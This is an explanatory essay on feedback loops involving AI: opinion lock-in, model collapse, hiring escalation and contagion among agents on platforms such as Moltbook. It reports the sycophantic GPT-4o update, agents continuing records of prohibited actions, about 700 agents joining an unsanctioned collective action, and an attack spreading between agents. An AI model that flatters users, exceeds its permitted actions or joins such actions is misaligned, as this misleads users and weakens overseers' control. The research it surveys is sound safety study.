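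Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, add conversation among people to the loop. Each person gets a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from other people. Errors grow by a factor α as people pass them on, and people catch or forget a share δ of their errors in each round. The AI then retrains on a mixture of old data and what people now believe. Before any filtering of the AI's output, the equations imply that errors die out only if

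(1 − δ)[α(1 − μ) + μ] < 1

With μ = 0.3 and α = 1.2, the left-hand side is 1.03 if people catch 10% of errors and 0.97 if they catch 15%, so a small improvement in checking would stop the growth. Reusing old data slows the loop but does not change whether errors grow, because the proportion of old data does not appear in the condition. In these equations the AI returns errors to society without enlarging them, and errors grow only if people exaggerate them when sharing them (α > 1). Bos and Bosi did not test any of this on data.

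### Evidence for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They gave 100 agents, all running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 Nano, opinions on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether a shrinking population would benefit future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" and revised their opinions. The authority ran on the same model and formed its view by reading the agents' opinions.

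On all four subjects, the agents' opinions became much more alike and ended clustered near one extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average opinion on whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had harmed her legacy by not retiring moved from near 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. Some individual statements became more moderate or hedged along the way.

The simulation shows that the loop can make opinions converge, but it probably overstates how easily people's opinions would. The researchers set how much the agents trusted the authority, and the agents received no new evidence. Since every agent ran on the same model, the final opinions may partly reflect that model's biases. The simulation also involved no retraining, because the authority read the agents' opinions again in each round.

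The researchers looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and scored their diversity from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated). Their main analysis covered concepts connected with morality, politics or religion. If the loop was operating, they expected diversity to decline over time, and faster after the site switched to a model version trained on newer human data.

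The evidence for the first prediction was mixed. The diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may rise because users learn to take advantage of the models' versatility. The evidence for the second prediction was stronger. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches for which there were data, although another measure pointed upwards after one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with lower diversity in all six versions of the analysis, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

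The timing is suggestive, because most other influences on what people discuss change gradually rather than on the day of a switch. But an update can change a model's style, abilities and refusals as well as its training data, and any of these could affect what people type. To establish a loop, researchers would have to show that the new version had learned from behaviour the old one influenced. Less varied messages also don't necessarily mean less varied beliefs. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and are not certain why the drops occurred.

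### Training on users' approval

A model can also learn from people's reactions to its replies. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

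OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

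OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. They included no test specifically for sycophancy, and the other automated tests generally looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. That response was a poor safeguard because the new signal had also rewarded approval, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the user trial too.

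OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is the clearest example in actual use of users' reactions pushing a model in a harmful direction, but it shows only part of a feedback loop, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days and its account doesn't describe any further training on reactions to the flattering version. The explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

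A longer loop could also change people's standards. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) calls it "performative target shift" when an AI system influences the preferences by which people later judge it. For example, if people grew used to flattery, they might start to give honest replies a thumbs-down. Satisfaction scores would then stay high even as the advice got worse.

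### Training on text that models wrote

A retraining loop can form without changing anyone's beliefs when people publish text written by models and developers collect it to train new models. This could cause model collapse, a decline in quality as successive models learn from the output of earlier ones.

When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare content is the easiest to lose. Suppose one text in 100 expresses an unusual opinion, and each model writes 100 texts to train the next. There is a 37% chance that none of those texts will contain the opinion. If none do, a model trained only on them cannot recover it. If the developer also keeps the original texts in the training data, the opinion survives, but as a smaller share of the total.

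Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared these two approaches in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, with each model writing new stories to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, errors rose with each round, and the later models produced garbled sentences. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested whether quality declines from its starting point, not whether human writing is essential.

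Adding new images to the old ones worked less well for one kind of image generator. Its errors still rose, though much more slowly than when new images replaced the old ones, and its pictures of faces lost details such as glasses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference mathematically for a simple linear model. If each round's output replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of error. If the output is added to the existing data, it makes up only 1/i of the total in round i, and the squared error it contributes is 1/i² as large. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. An intermediate approach uses only synthetic data (data that a model generated) but more of it each round. The errors then add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

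| Training data in each round | Error after 10 rounds (first model = 1) | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's output only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All earlier data plus the latest output | at most 1.55 | at most 1.63 |

Researchers also mean different things by "collapse". *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the previous paper, identifies eight definitions in 28 publications. Some count any increase in error as collapse, while others require error to grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on developers discarding all their old data after every round, which is unrealistic, but they consider the loss of rare material a real threat.

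The theoretical results seem to conflict partly because they define collapse differently. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that when data accumulate, models can avoid collapse under standard assumptions even as the share of real data approaches zero, though it also constructs artificial cases where collapse is rapid. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that even a small fraction of synthetic data can keep error above a certain floor, however much data the developer adds. That error need not grow from one model to the next, so the harm may be lasting without being runaway. The floor may also be avoidable. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that it appears when a linear model trains on a mixture of real and synthetic data, but not when training follows a simple two-stage procedure.

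As of 2026, researchers broadly agree about the extreme cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and describes research showing that a high enough proportion of real data keeps training stable. The public web is still far from purely synthetic. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

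AI text is also unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages from the sites most central to the web's network of links, and on 27.5% of pages from the least central. Developers who favour well-connected sites would therefore collect less of it. But small businesses, local organisations and personal sites make up much of the less connected web, so this choice could also exclude some of the rare material that models are most likely to lose.

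### What recommender studies have shown

Recommenders have learned from behaviour they influence for much longer than chatbots have, so studies of them may help show where retraining leads. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 studies of social media, online shopping, navigation and generative AI, and described the findings as often inconsistent. For example, Qiu and colleagues cite randomised trials, observational studies and simulations that found echo chamber effects, in which people mostly encounter views like their own, but also studies with opposing results, and systematic reviews have not settled the question.

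Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose ten readers each buy one novel a year, all different, and a recommender then leads them all to buy the same three bestsellers instead. A study would find that diversity rose from one title to three if it measured individual readers, but fell from ten to three if it measured the whole market.

Simulations can follow a feedback loop through many rounds, but the results depend on assumptions about how people respond. Observational studies use real behaviour but can't easily distinguish a recommender's influence from the tastes people already had. Controlled experiments can identify cause and effect, but they usually require a platform's cooperation, and platforms rarely share the results of their own trials with outside researchers.

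Even a controlled experiment can miss the feedback. Suppose 5% of shoppers would buy a certain pair of headphones if nobody received recommendations. The shop then recommends them to half its customers, and 12% of that group buy a pair. Their purchases and reviews move the headphones up the bestseller list, which the other half also see, so 8% of the other half buy them too. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 4 percentage points, although purchases in the first group rose by 7. The comparison leaves out the 3 points that spread through the list, and this kind of spread keeps a feedback loop going.

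Results for recommenders may not apply to assistants. Qiu and colleagues point out that recommenders tailor suggestions to each user, while developers mostly train a language model on all its users' combined preferences. Tailoring might divide people into groups that each hear their own views, while training on combined preferences might make everyone's views more alike. Personalised assistants could use both approaches, with a shared model that learns from everyone and a separate memory for each user.

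## Competition: when one person's assistant makes others need one

People who would rather not use an assistant may have to start because others have. In a simple example, 100,000 job seekers each send ten applications, and 10,000 openings each go to an applicant picked at random. Every opening attracts 100 applications, so each job seeker gets 0.1 offers on average. A tenth of them then get assistants and send 50 applications each. They average 0.36 offers, while the others, who still send ten, fall to 0.07. If the others get assistants too, every opening attracts 500 applications and everyone is back at 0.1.

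In competitive escalation, one party's use of an assistant leaves others worse off, so they adopt an assistant or use theirs more, which in turn puts pressure on the first party. This loop can run without mistaken beliefs or retraining. Everyone in the example makes a sensible choice at each step, but together they produce five times as many applications for the same number of jobs.

### Richardson's arms race

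The standard mathematics of escalation comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began to write equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. As Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets them out, they are

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The reaction strengths k and l measure how fast each side arms in response to the other's weapons. The restraints α and β measure how much a side's own weapons slow its arming, through fatigue and expense. The grievances g and h are constant pressures to arm that exist even if the other side has no weapons, and they are negative for a side that is content.

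If y stays fixed, x stops changing when it reaches (ky + g)/α. One more unit of y therefore raises x by k/α, and in the same way one more unit of x raises y by l/β. The loop gain is the product of the two responses, kl/(αβ), so the race settles if

kl < αβ

This argument lets the sides take turns, but the condition is the same when both move at once. The distance from equilibrium is then a sum of two terms that change as e^(λt), where the two values of λ solve

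λ² + (α + β)λ + (αβ − kl) = 0

Both solutions are real, and their sum, −(α + β), is negative. If αβ > kl, their product is positive, so both are negative and the distance shrinks. If αβ < kl, one solution is positive and the distance grows.

In the following table both sides start with no arms, both restraints are 2 and both grievances are 10. Only the reaction strengths differ.

| Time | Each side's arms, k = l = 1 (kl = 1, αβ = 4) | Each side's arms, k = l = 3 (kl = 9, αβ = 4) |
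|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.3 | 17 |
| 2 years | 8.6 | 64 |
| 3 years | 9.5 | 191 |
| Long run | 10 | No limit |

Even the stable race is costly. Without any reaction to each other, the two sides would each stop at 5.

Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before 1914. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reports that combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, with an estimated balance point of about £195 million. Spending exceeded that point by about £4 million in 1909, then by £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million in the next four years. The excess roughly doubled every year, as the unstable case predicts.

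The fit is striking, but it rests on four data points and on the assumption that the two alliances were identical. Smith points out that spending would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry drove its own budget, or if both sides were responding to a third party. Later studies found only limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. Spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 was one of the better cases, and the relationship seems to have stopped holding around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

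Richardson also considered a version in which each side responds to the gap between their arms levels, so that it arms faster only when it is behind. In that version, arms levels always settle if there is some restraint, however strongly the sides react. A wish to keep up with others is therefore not enough to cause runaway in this model.

### Applicants and employers

In hiring, x can be the number of applications each person sends and y how heavily employers rely on automated screening. More applications push employers to screen by machine, and applicants who expect a machine to reject them apply more widely and tailor each application to the screen. The effort of applying used to be a strong restraint, and assistants weaken it. If both reaction strengths are 1 and both restraints are 2, the loop is stable. If assistants reduce the applicants' restraint to 0.4 without making anyone more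 competitive, αβ falls to 0.8, below the product of the reaction strengths, which is still 1, and the loop becomes unstable.

Applying for jobs has become cheap. Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring-software company Greenhouse, told Fortune (2026) that for about $20 a job seeker can buy a tool advertised as applying to every job on Greenhouse. The average opening on Greenhouse attracted 116 applications in 2022 and 244 in 2025, according to Black Enterprise's *Your AI-Generated Resume Could Be Hurting Your Job Search* (2026). Ashby (2026), another hiring-software company, analysed more than 100 million applications and found that the number per hire had tripled since 2021 to over 300, and that a candidate's chance of an interview had fallen by about half.

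Employers have responded with AI of their own. Hindustan Times' *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters* cites LinkedIn data in which two-thirds of recruiters planned to use more AI for screening calls. Chait calls this process an "AI doom loop". Part of it may stem from applicants' false belief that software automatically rejects résumés. Black Enterprise describes a study in which 92% of 25 US recruiters said their systems did not automatically reject résumés for content, formatting or design, though some systems rank or score applicants. The sample is tiny, but applicants who fear an automatic filter will tailor their résumés to it even if it doesn't exist.

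Much of the increase in these figures could have happened without a feedback loop. BambooHR's *More Applicants, Fewer Hires* (2026) reports that completed hires among the company's customers have fallen every year since 2022, which raises the number of applications per hire even if nobody changes how they apply. Applications per hire in Ashby's data for Europe, the Middle East and Africa doubled between 2021 and 2026, but they rose most sharply from 2022 into 2023, when ChatGPT was new (Ashby, 2026).

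Estimates of the increase in applications per person also vary widely. Greenhouse found that the average candidate sends 239% more applications than before ChatGPT, whereas LinkedIn's chief executive puts the increase since before the pandemic at 30% (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). Joveo (2026), a recruitment-advertising company, found up to nine times as many applicants in some occupations in November 2025 as three years earlier, but no meaningful increase for licensed jobs tied to a location. Assistants make applying easier but can't supply a licence, so this pattern fits the idea that easier applications drove the rise. However, a slump in office hiring would produce much the same pattern.

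The most direct evidence against runaway comes from the hiring-software company ICIMS. Its *Tech Layoff Headlines Are Masking a Surge in AI-Driven Hiring Demand* (2026) reports that US applications in May 2026 were 11% lower than a year earlier, while openings were 9% higher. Applications per opening had therefore fallen by about 18%. In July they were still about 9% lower than a year earlier, based on figures in a later ICIMS report (2026). ICIMS's customers may not be typical, since they averaged only 31 applicants per opening in April (ICIMS, 2026). But a runaway loop across the whole labour market should have shown up in their figures too.

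### What AI did to the cover letter

More reliable evidence on one step of the loop comes from Freelancer.com, a website where freelancers bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. On 19 April 2023 the site released a tool that wrote a proposal in one click, but only for members on its more expensive plans. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared freelancers with and without access to the tool, before and after its release, using data on 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured how well each proposal was tailored to the job by how closely its important words matched those in the job description.

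Proposals written with the tool were 1.3 standard deviations more tailored, and people who had previously written generic proposals gained the most from access. The link between a tailored proposal and a callback (a private chat with the employer) soon weakened by 52%, and the link with a job offer disappeared. Employers instead paid more attention to freelancers' past work and reviews, whose link with callbacks grew 22% stronger.

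Tailoring's effect on callbacks fell by 70% in AI-assisted proposals. More important for escalation, it also fell by 36% in proposals written without the tool, because employers could not see who had used it. A freelancer who spent half an hour on a careful proposal therefore got less for the effort once other people could produce one in seconds. Some of the "unassisted" proposals may have come from ChatGPT, which would account for part of the 36%.

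Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, estimated what would happen on the same site if proposals carried no information. Before AI writing tools spread, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in how well a proposal was tailored as much as a $26 cut in price. Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data for that period, then removed the proposals. In this simulation, the most able fifth of freelancers won 19% fewer jobs, the least able fifth won 14% more, and average wages fell by 5%. Able freelancers tended to charge more, and without proposals they had little to justify the higher price.

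Those losses come from a simulation. In the actual market, Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, freelancers' asking prices or their pay, at least in the first five months. Reviews probably made up for some of the lost information, which would help established freelancers and hurt newcomers. The number of bids did not surge either. Cui and colleagues suggest that one reason is Freelancer.com's limit on bids, which is 6 a month on the free plan and 100 on the cheapest plan that included the tool. The study therefore shows that one person's assistant can devalue another person's effort, but it could not show whether people respond by applying more, because the site's rules limited applications.

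### Races to commit and to decide

Assistants that negotiate could start a different race. Gabriel and colleagues expect competition over commitments, which are promises or threats that an assistant can make binding. For example, a bicycle might be worth £200 to its seller and £300 to a buyer, so any price in between benefits both. If the seller's assistant first proves that it cannot accept less than £290, the buyer does best to pay £290 and gain £10. If the buyer's assistant first proves that it cannot pay more than £210, the seller does best to accept £210, so in either case the side that commits first gets £90 of the £100 gain.

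For this reason, Gabriel and colleagues expect the assistants that are most successful for their principals to be those that commit "the fastest and the hardest". A commitment is useless if it comes second or if the other side expects it to be withdrawn. Once some sellers have such assistants, buyers need them too. This race can also end worse than the one in job applications, because if both assistants commit before either has seen the other's commitment, there is no sale and both sides lose. Gabriel and colleagues note that the harm is small when two friends are choosing a restaurant, but that commitment can also be a tool for coercion.

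The same ability could end the race if each assistant can verify what the other has committed to. Each side could submit a program that reads the other's program before acting, agrees to £250 if the two are identical, and otherwise refuses to trade. Each side then gains £50, and a side that switches to a greedier program gains nothing. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. This is all theory, and Gabriel and colleagues offer no data on how often real assistants would face such bargains.

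Pressure to decide quickly can spread in a similar way. If one bidder for a flat decides within seconds, a rival who takes a day to think will find it gone, and will have to decide faster next time or delegate the decision. Applying early already helps job seekers to some extent. Joveo found that recruiters often hired from the first wave of applicants and never reached better candidates further down the queue, so an assistant that applies within minutes of a job being posted pushes slower applicants back. Besides wasting effort, this race leaves people less time to notice mistakes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes insufficient reaction time among the ways people can lose control.

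A laboratory experiment supports the idea that competitors take risks to catch up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played rival companies for about ten rounds on average. In each round they could develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had made the most progress at the end won. Falling behind led participants towards unsafe development. The game was designed as a race, so the result shows how competitors can respond to being behind, but not how often real markets put them in that position.

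In hiring, at least, faster applications have not produced faster decisions. Ashby found that the time to hire in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had stayed between 37 and 43 days since 2021. Interviews and notice periods take as long as before, and an applicant's assistant can do little to shorten either.

### Where an escalation stops

Competitive escalation can be wasteful without running away. In the example at the start of this section, suppose an offer is worth £1,000 to a job seeker and each application costs £10 in time and effort. Another application is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1%, so people stop when each opening has 100 applications. If assistants reduce the cost to £2, the break-even chance falls to 0.2% and applications level off at 500 per opening.

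Each job seeker spends £100 in both cases, first on ten applications at £10 each and then on 50 at £2 each. The 0.1 offers they can each expect are also worth £100, so competition leaves them with no expected net gain. Employers have five times as many applications to read in the second case.

A charge of £8 per application would bring the cost of applying back to £10 and the number of applications back to 100 per opening, but job seekers would still spend £100 each, £80 of it on the charge. A limit of ten applications per person would have the same effect on employers and cost each job seeker only £20. OpenAI already limits candidates to five applications in six months, according to Hindustan Times. A limit at one employer protects that employer's recruiters, but applicants can send their extra applications to other companies.

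Use may also be rising through ordinary adoption, as people get assistants to save time and would do so even if nobody else had one. This growth levels off once most people who want an assistant have one. Greenhouse reports that 65% of candidates already use AI at some point when they apply, so the share of users can grow by at most about half. The number of applications each user sends has no such limit, so it is the better figure to watch for signs of escalation.

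To tell ordinary adoption from escalation, researchers would need to know how people respond to other people's assistants. They could offer free assistants to a tenth of job seekers in some towns and to half in others, chosen at random, and follow the people who received no offer. Those people should behave the same in both kinds of town if use is ordinary adoption, but if it is escalation, they should send more applications or buy assistants themselves where more of their rivals have one. Comparing towns in the same months would also separate this effect from a national fall in hiring.

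The size of people's response to their rivals would then show whether the escalation settles. If people send 5% more applications when their rivals send 10% more, the loop gain is 0.5 and the escalation settles. If they send over 10% more, the gain is above 1 and the escalation continues. The platforms' published averages don't isolate this response, because they also reflect changes in the number of jobs and how easy it is to apply.

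## Assistants reacting to other assistants

In the job market, assistants affect one another indirectly, through the number of applications and how employers screen them. Assistants can also exchange messages directly, so each one's reply becomes the other's next input.

Suppose a restaurant's assistant misreads an old headline and asks a fish supplier's assistant whether the port strike will delay Friday's order. There is no strike, and the supplier's assistant has no information about the port, but it replies that the strike may well cause delays. This looks like confirmation from someone in the trade, so the restaurant's assistant warns the restaurant's other suppliers, whose assistants ask the fish supplier about the strike. By the afternoon the fish supplier's assistant has received three more reports, all based on the same headline. If it counts them separately, it mistakes repetition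 for new evidence, as the people in Qiu and colleagues' model did.

An exchange between two assistants may not stop on its own, because each may reply to every message, even "Thanks, that's everything". Two people on the phone stop when they get bored, run out of time or realise that neither of them knows anything about the subject. If each message has a 90% chance of drawing a reply, the exchange lasts ten messages on average. At 99% it lasts a hundred, and if a reply always follows, it never ends. In a group chat, one message can draw replies from several assistants, so the number of messages can also grow from one round to the next.

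### Errors that build up without a loop

Passing messages along can corrupt information even without feedback. Hammond and colleagues had AI repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles and, after each rewrite, measured the share of questions about the articles that still got correct answers. That share fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). The paper describes the experiment as evidence that repeated edits can amplify or introduce inaccuracies.

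A steady loss is enough to explain these figures. If every rewrite loses 6% of the correct answers that remain, eight rewrites leave

0.96 × 0.94⁸ ≈ 0.59

The errors accumulate, but no rewrite has to do more damage than the one before. The text also moves in only one direction, so the eighth version cannot affect the first. The chain would become a loop if the original publisher's assistant compared its article with the rewrites and "corrected" it to match them.

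### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, R. *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (2026) defines its basic form as the average number of new infections that one infectious person causes in a group where everyone is susceptible. For AI agents, it is the number of further agents that one agent's behaviour sets off. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, write the simplest case as

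R = d × q

where d is the number of agents that an affected agent passes the behaviour to before someone corrects or isolates it, and q is the chance that each of them adopts it.

If d is 4 and q is 0.2, R is 0.8, and a spread that starts with one agent reaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents on average, including the first. If q rises to 0.3, R is 1.2 and the spread can grow, but it may still die out by chance. If every affected agent contacts exactly four others, about 60% of spreads that start with one agent die out. The rest grow until enough agents are affected that R falls to 1.

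The threshold is the same as for loop gain, but the behaviour need not return to the agent that began it. The feedback occurs across the population, as more affected agents produce more new ones. If the number of affected agents doubles each round, it grows from one to about a thousand in ten rounds and to about a million in ten more. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation with up to a million agents in which a single manipulated image spread at about this pace.

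An average can hide large differences between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied an attack that spreads among language-model agents. In its test runs, 43% of the agents that caught the attack early enough to pass it on did not infect any others, while the most infectious fifth caused 62% of the spread. An outbreak's growth therefore depended heavily on whether it reached an agent whose work many others read. Checking the output of those few agents would prevent a disproportionate share of the spread.

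Agents may also continue behaviour that they would rarely start. Wu and colleagues tested four model configurations on 20 scenarios. When the agents received an ordinary task, they took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of cases. When they received a record of unfinished work heading towards that action and were told to continue, they took it in 40% to 95% of cases. This matters in a large population because one bad start is enough. If the chance of a bad start is 1 in 10,000 per decision, there is a 63% chance of at least one in 10,000 independent decisions.

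Wu and colleagues could not estimate R because their experiment measured a single step, with no agent passing the behaviour on to another. It also presented the record as the agent's own unfinished work, which may be more persuasive than a message from a stranger. The experiment was a response to an episode in July 2026 in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined an unsanctioned collective action, according to the evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That count does not determine R either, since agents with similar tasks and inputs may act alike without influencing one another.

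### Six agents and a nine-day exchange

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) watched exchanges between agents start and stop. They ran six agents for two weeks, four on one chat server and two on another. Each agent had an email account, long-term memory and control of its own virtual computer. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

The work on loops began with a false alarm. Some of the agents seemed to be replying to one another endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

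The researchers then tried to cause a loop on purpose, with mixed success. They told an agent to watch its files until nothing changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. When they told it to keep updating a file and checking whether the file was out of date, it started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. In a third attempt, two agents compared notes on their projects. One mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, but the exchange ended without intervention after about six minutes.

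In the fourth attempt, a researcher instructed two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, although the opening message had only raised coordination as a question.

This exchange lasted nine days but did not run away. Each message called for one reply, so the instruction fixed R at exactly 1, and 60,000 tokens over that period is only about 5,000 words a day. The result shows that agents can follow an open-ended instruction for a long time without questioning it. It is less clear whether they would get into such an exchange unprompted, since the two attempts that gave them a natural place to stop both ended within minutes.

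The same study contains a better example of agents reinforcing each other's mistakes. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and chat accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the message, but they checked it by asking the owner's chat account, which an impostor would have controlled. They then compared conclusions, and one described their agreement as "good redundancy". Because both checks depended on the same account, the agreement made the agents' answers more confident but not more reliable.

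The same two agents also corrected a mistake by messaging each other. One had refused a researcher's request to move a file, while the other had complied. After they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, the first warned that the request fitted a pattern of manipulation, and the second adopted the more cautious policy. Shapira and colleagues had not asked them to discuss the request.

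The setting was small and artificial. A study of six agents can show what is possible but not how often it happens, and the researchers were looking for failures. People initiated most of what the agents did. The agents rarely took initiative even when their owners told them to, and their scheduled tasks often failed to run.

### Moltbook

A much larger natural case began in January 2026 with the launch of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Agents post, comment and vote as people do on Reddit, and the feed can rank posts by votes, so popularity could reinforce itself in several ways.

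Activity on the site as a whole has not shown runaway growth. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed the site's first eight months, when about 185,000 active agents wrote 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. Within individual discussions, the rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as researchers had earlier found on Twitter.

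De Marzo and colleagues also tested whether comments mainly set off further comments. If each comment drew one reply on average, the length of reply chains would grow with the square root of a discussion's size, so a discussion 100 times as large would have chains about 10 times as long. On Moltbook, they were only about 1.6 times as long. Among discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain typically had three steps. Agents mostly answered the original post, so larger discussions had more direct replies but only slightly longer chains.

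The test leaves out the discussions where a runaway would be easiest to find. It covers only posts with fewer than 100 comments, and the 0.5% of posts above that limit hold about 62% of all comments. De Marzo and colleagues also removed posts that spam programs had flooded with roughly 10 million comments. This spam was the site's most explosive activity, but a script that posts the same text thousands of times doesn't need replies to keep going.

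*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for influence on individual agents during the first month and reports that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes. For each agent, it measured the share of posts that came after the most upvoted one. This share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma, the site's running score of approval, and fell to about 35% for agents with little.

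Chance accounts for some of this pattern. If any of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be its most upvoted, the average share of its posts that come after that one is (n − 1)/(2n). That is 33% for an agent with three posts and just under 50% for one with hundreds. Only the popular agents clearly exceeded the chance level, and their result may be partly or wholly due to the launch. Posts from the first weeks had the largest audience, so an agent's most upvoted post may often have come early, before most of its other posts.

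Hostility clustered within threads. When the opening post was hostile, 13.7% of the comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of later ones were too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. A contentious subject could produce the same clusters without contagion. The direct replies are more informative, and they suggest that quarrels rarely escalated. Most hostile comments drew no reply, and most of the replies to the others were neutral. Human commenters on Reddit were hostile considerably more often.

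Agents also had few repeated interactions from which a feedback loop could form. Feng and colleagues found that commenting was mutual in only 2.9% of pairs, and that nearly two-thirds of posts received no comments.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, describe "interaction without influence". They found that the average content of posts soon settled down, but individual agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they dealt with, and no lasting leaders emerged. This seems to conflict with *MoltNet*, which found that 71% of the agents it analysed drifted away from their stated personas after their most upvoted post. But the two studies set different standards. Li, Li and Zhou count a change as social influence only if it exceeds the drift that would have happened anyway. *MoltNet* compares posts before and after the upvotes, and its own data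 show that agents drifted from their personas over their first week in any case.

### How much of Moltbook was human

Some of the most striking behaviour on Moltbook may not have come from agents reacting to each other. In the site's first days, agents appeared to found a religion, claim consciousness and declare hostility to humanity, and screenshots spread around the world. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traced six such episodes to their apparent origins and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts that showed signs of human involvement, the site's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

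Li's main evidence is when agents post. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the average gap, counting a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% appeared autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

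A security breach took the site offline for 44 hours, and people then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Nearly 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened had irregular timing, far above the overall share. This is what one would expect if attentive people were behind the irregular accounts.

Irregular timing is still imperfect evidence of a human, because scheduled tasks often failed in the same software when Shapira and colleagues' agents used it. More importantly for the study of feedback, agents that respond to other agents would also post in bursts, so the method could mistake a real loop among agents for human prompting. Li tried to limit this problem by timing only posts, not comments. An independent measure based on promotional language and similar signs of human involvement did not match the timing, so it offers no further support.

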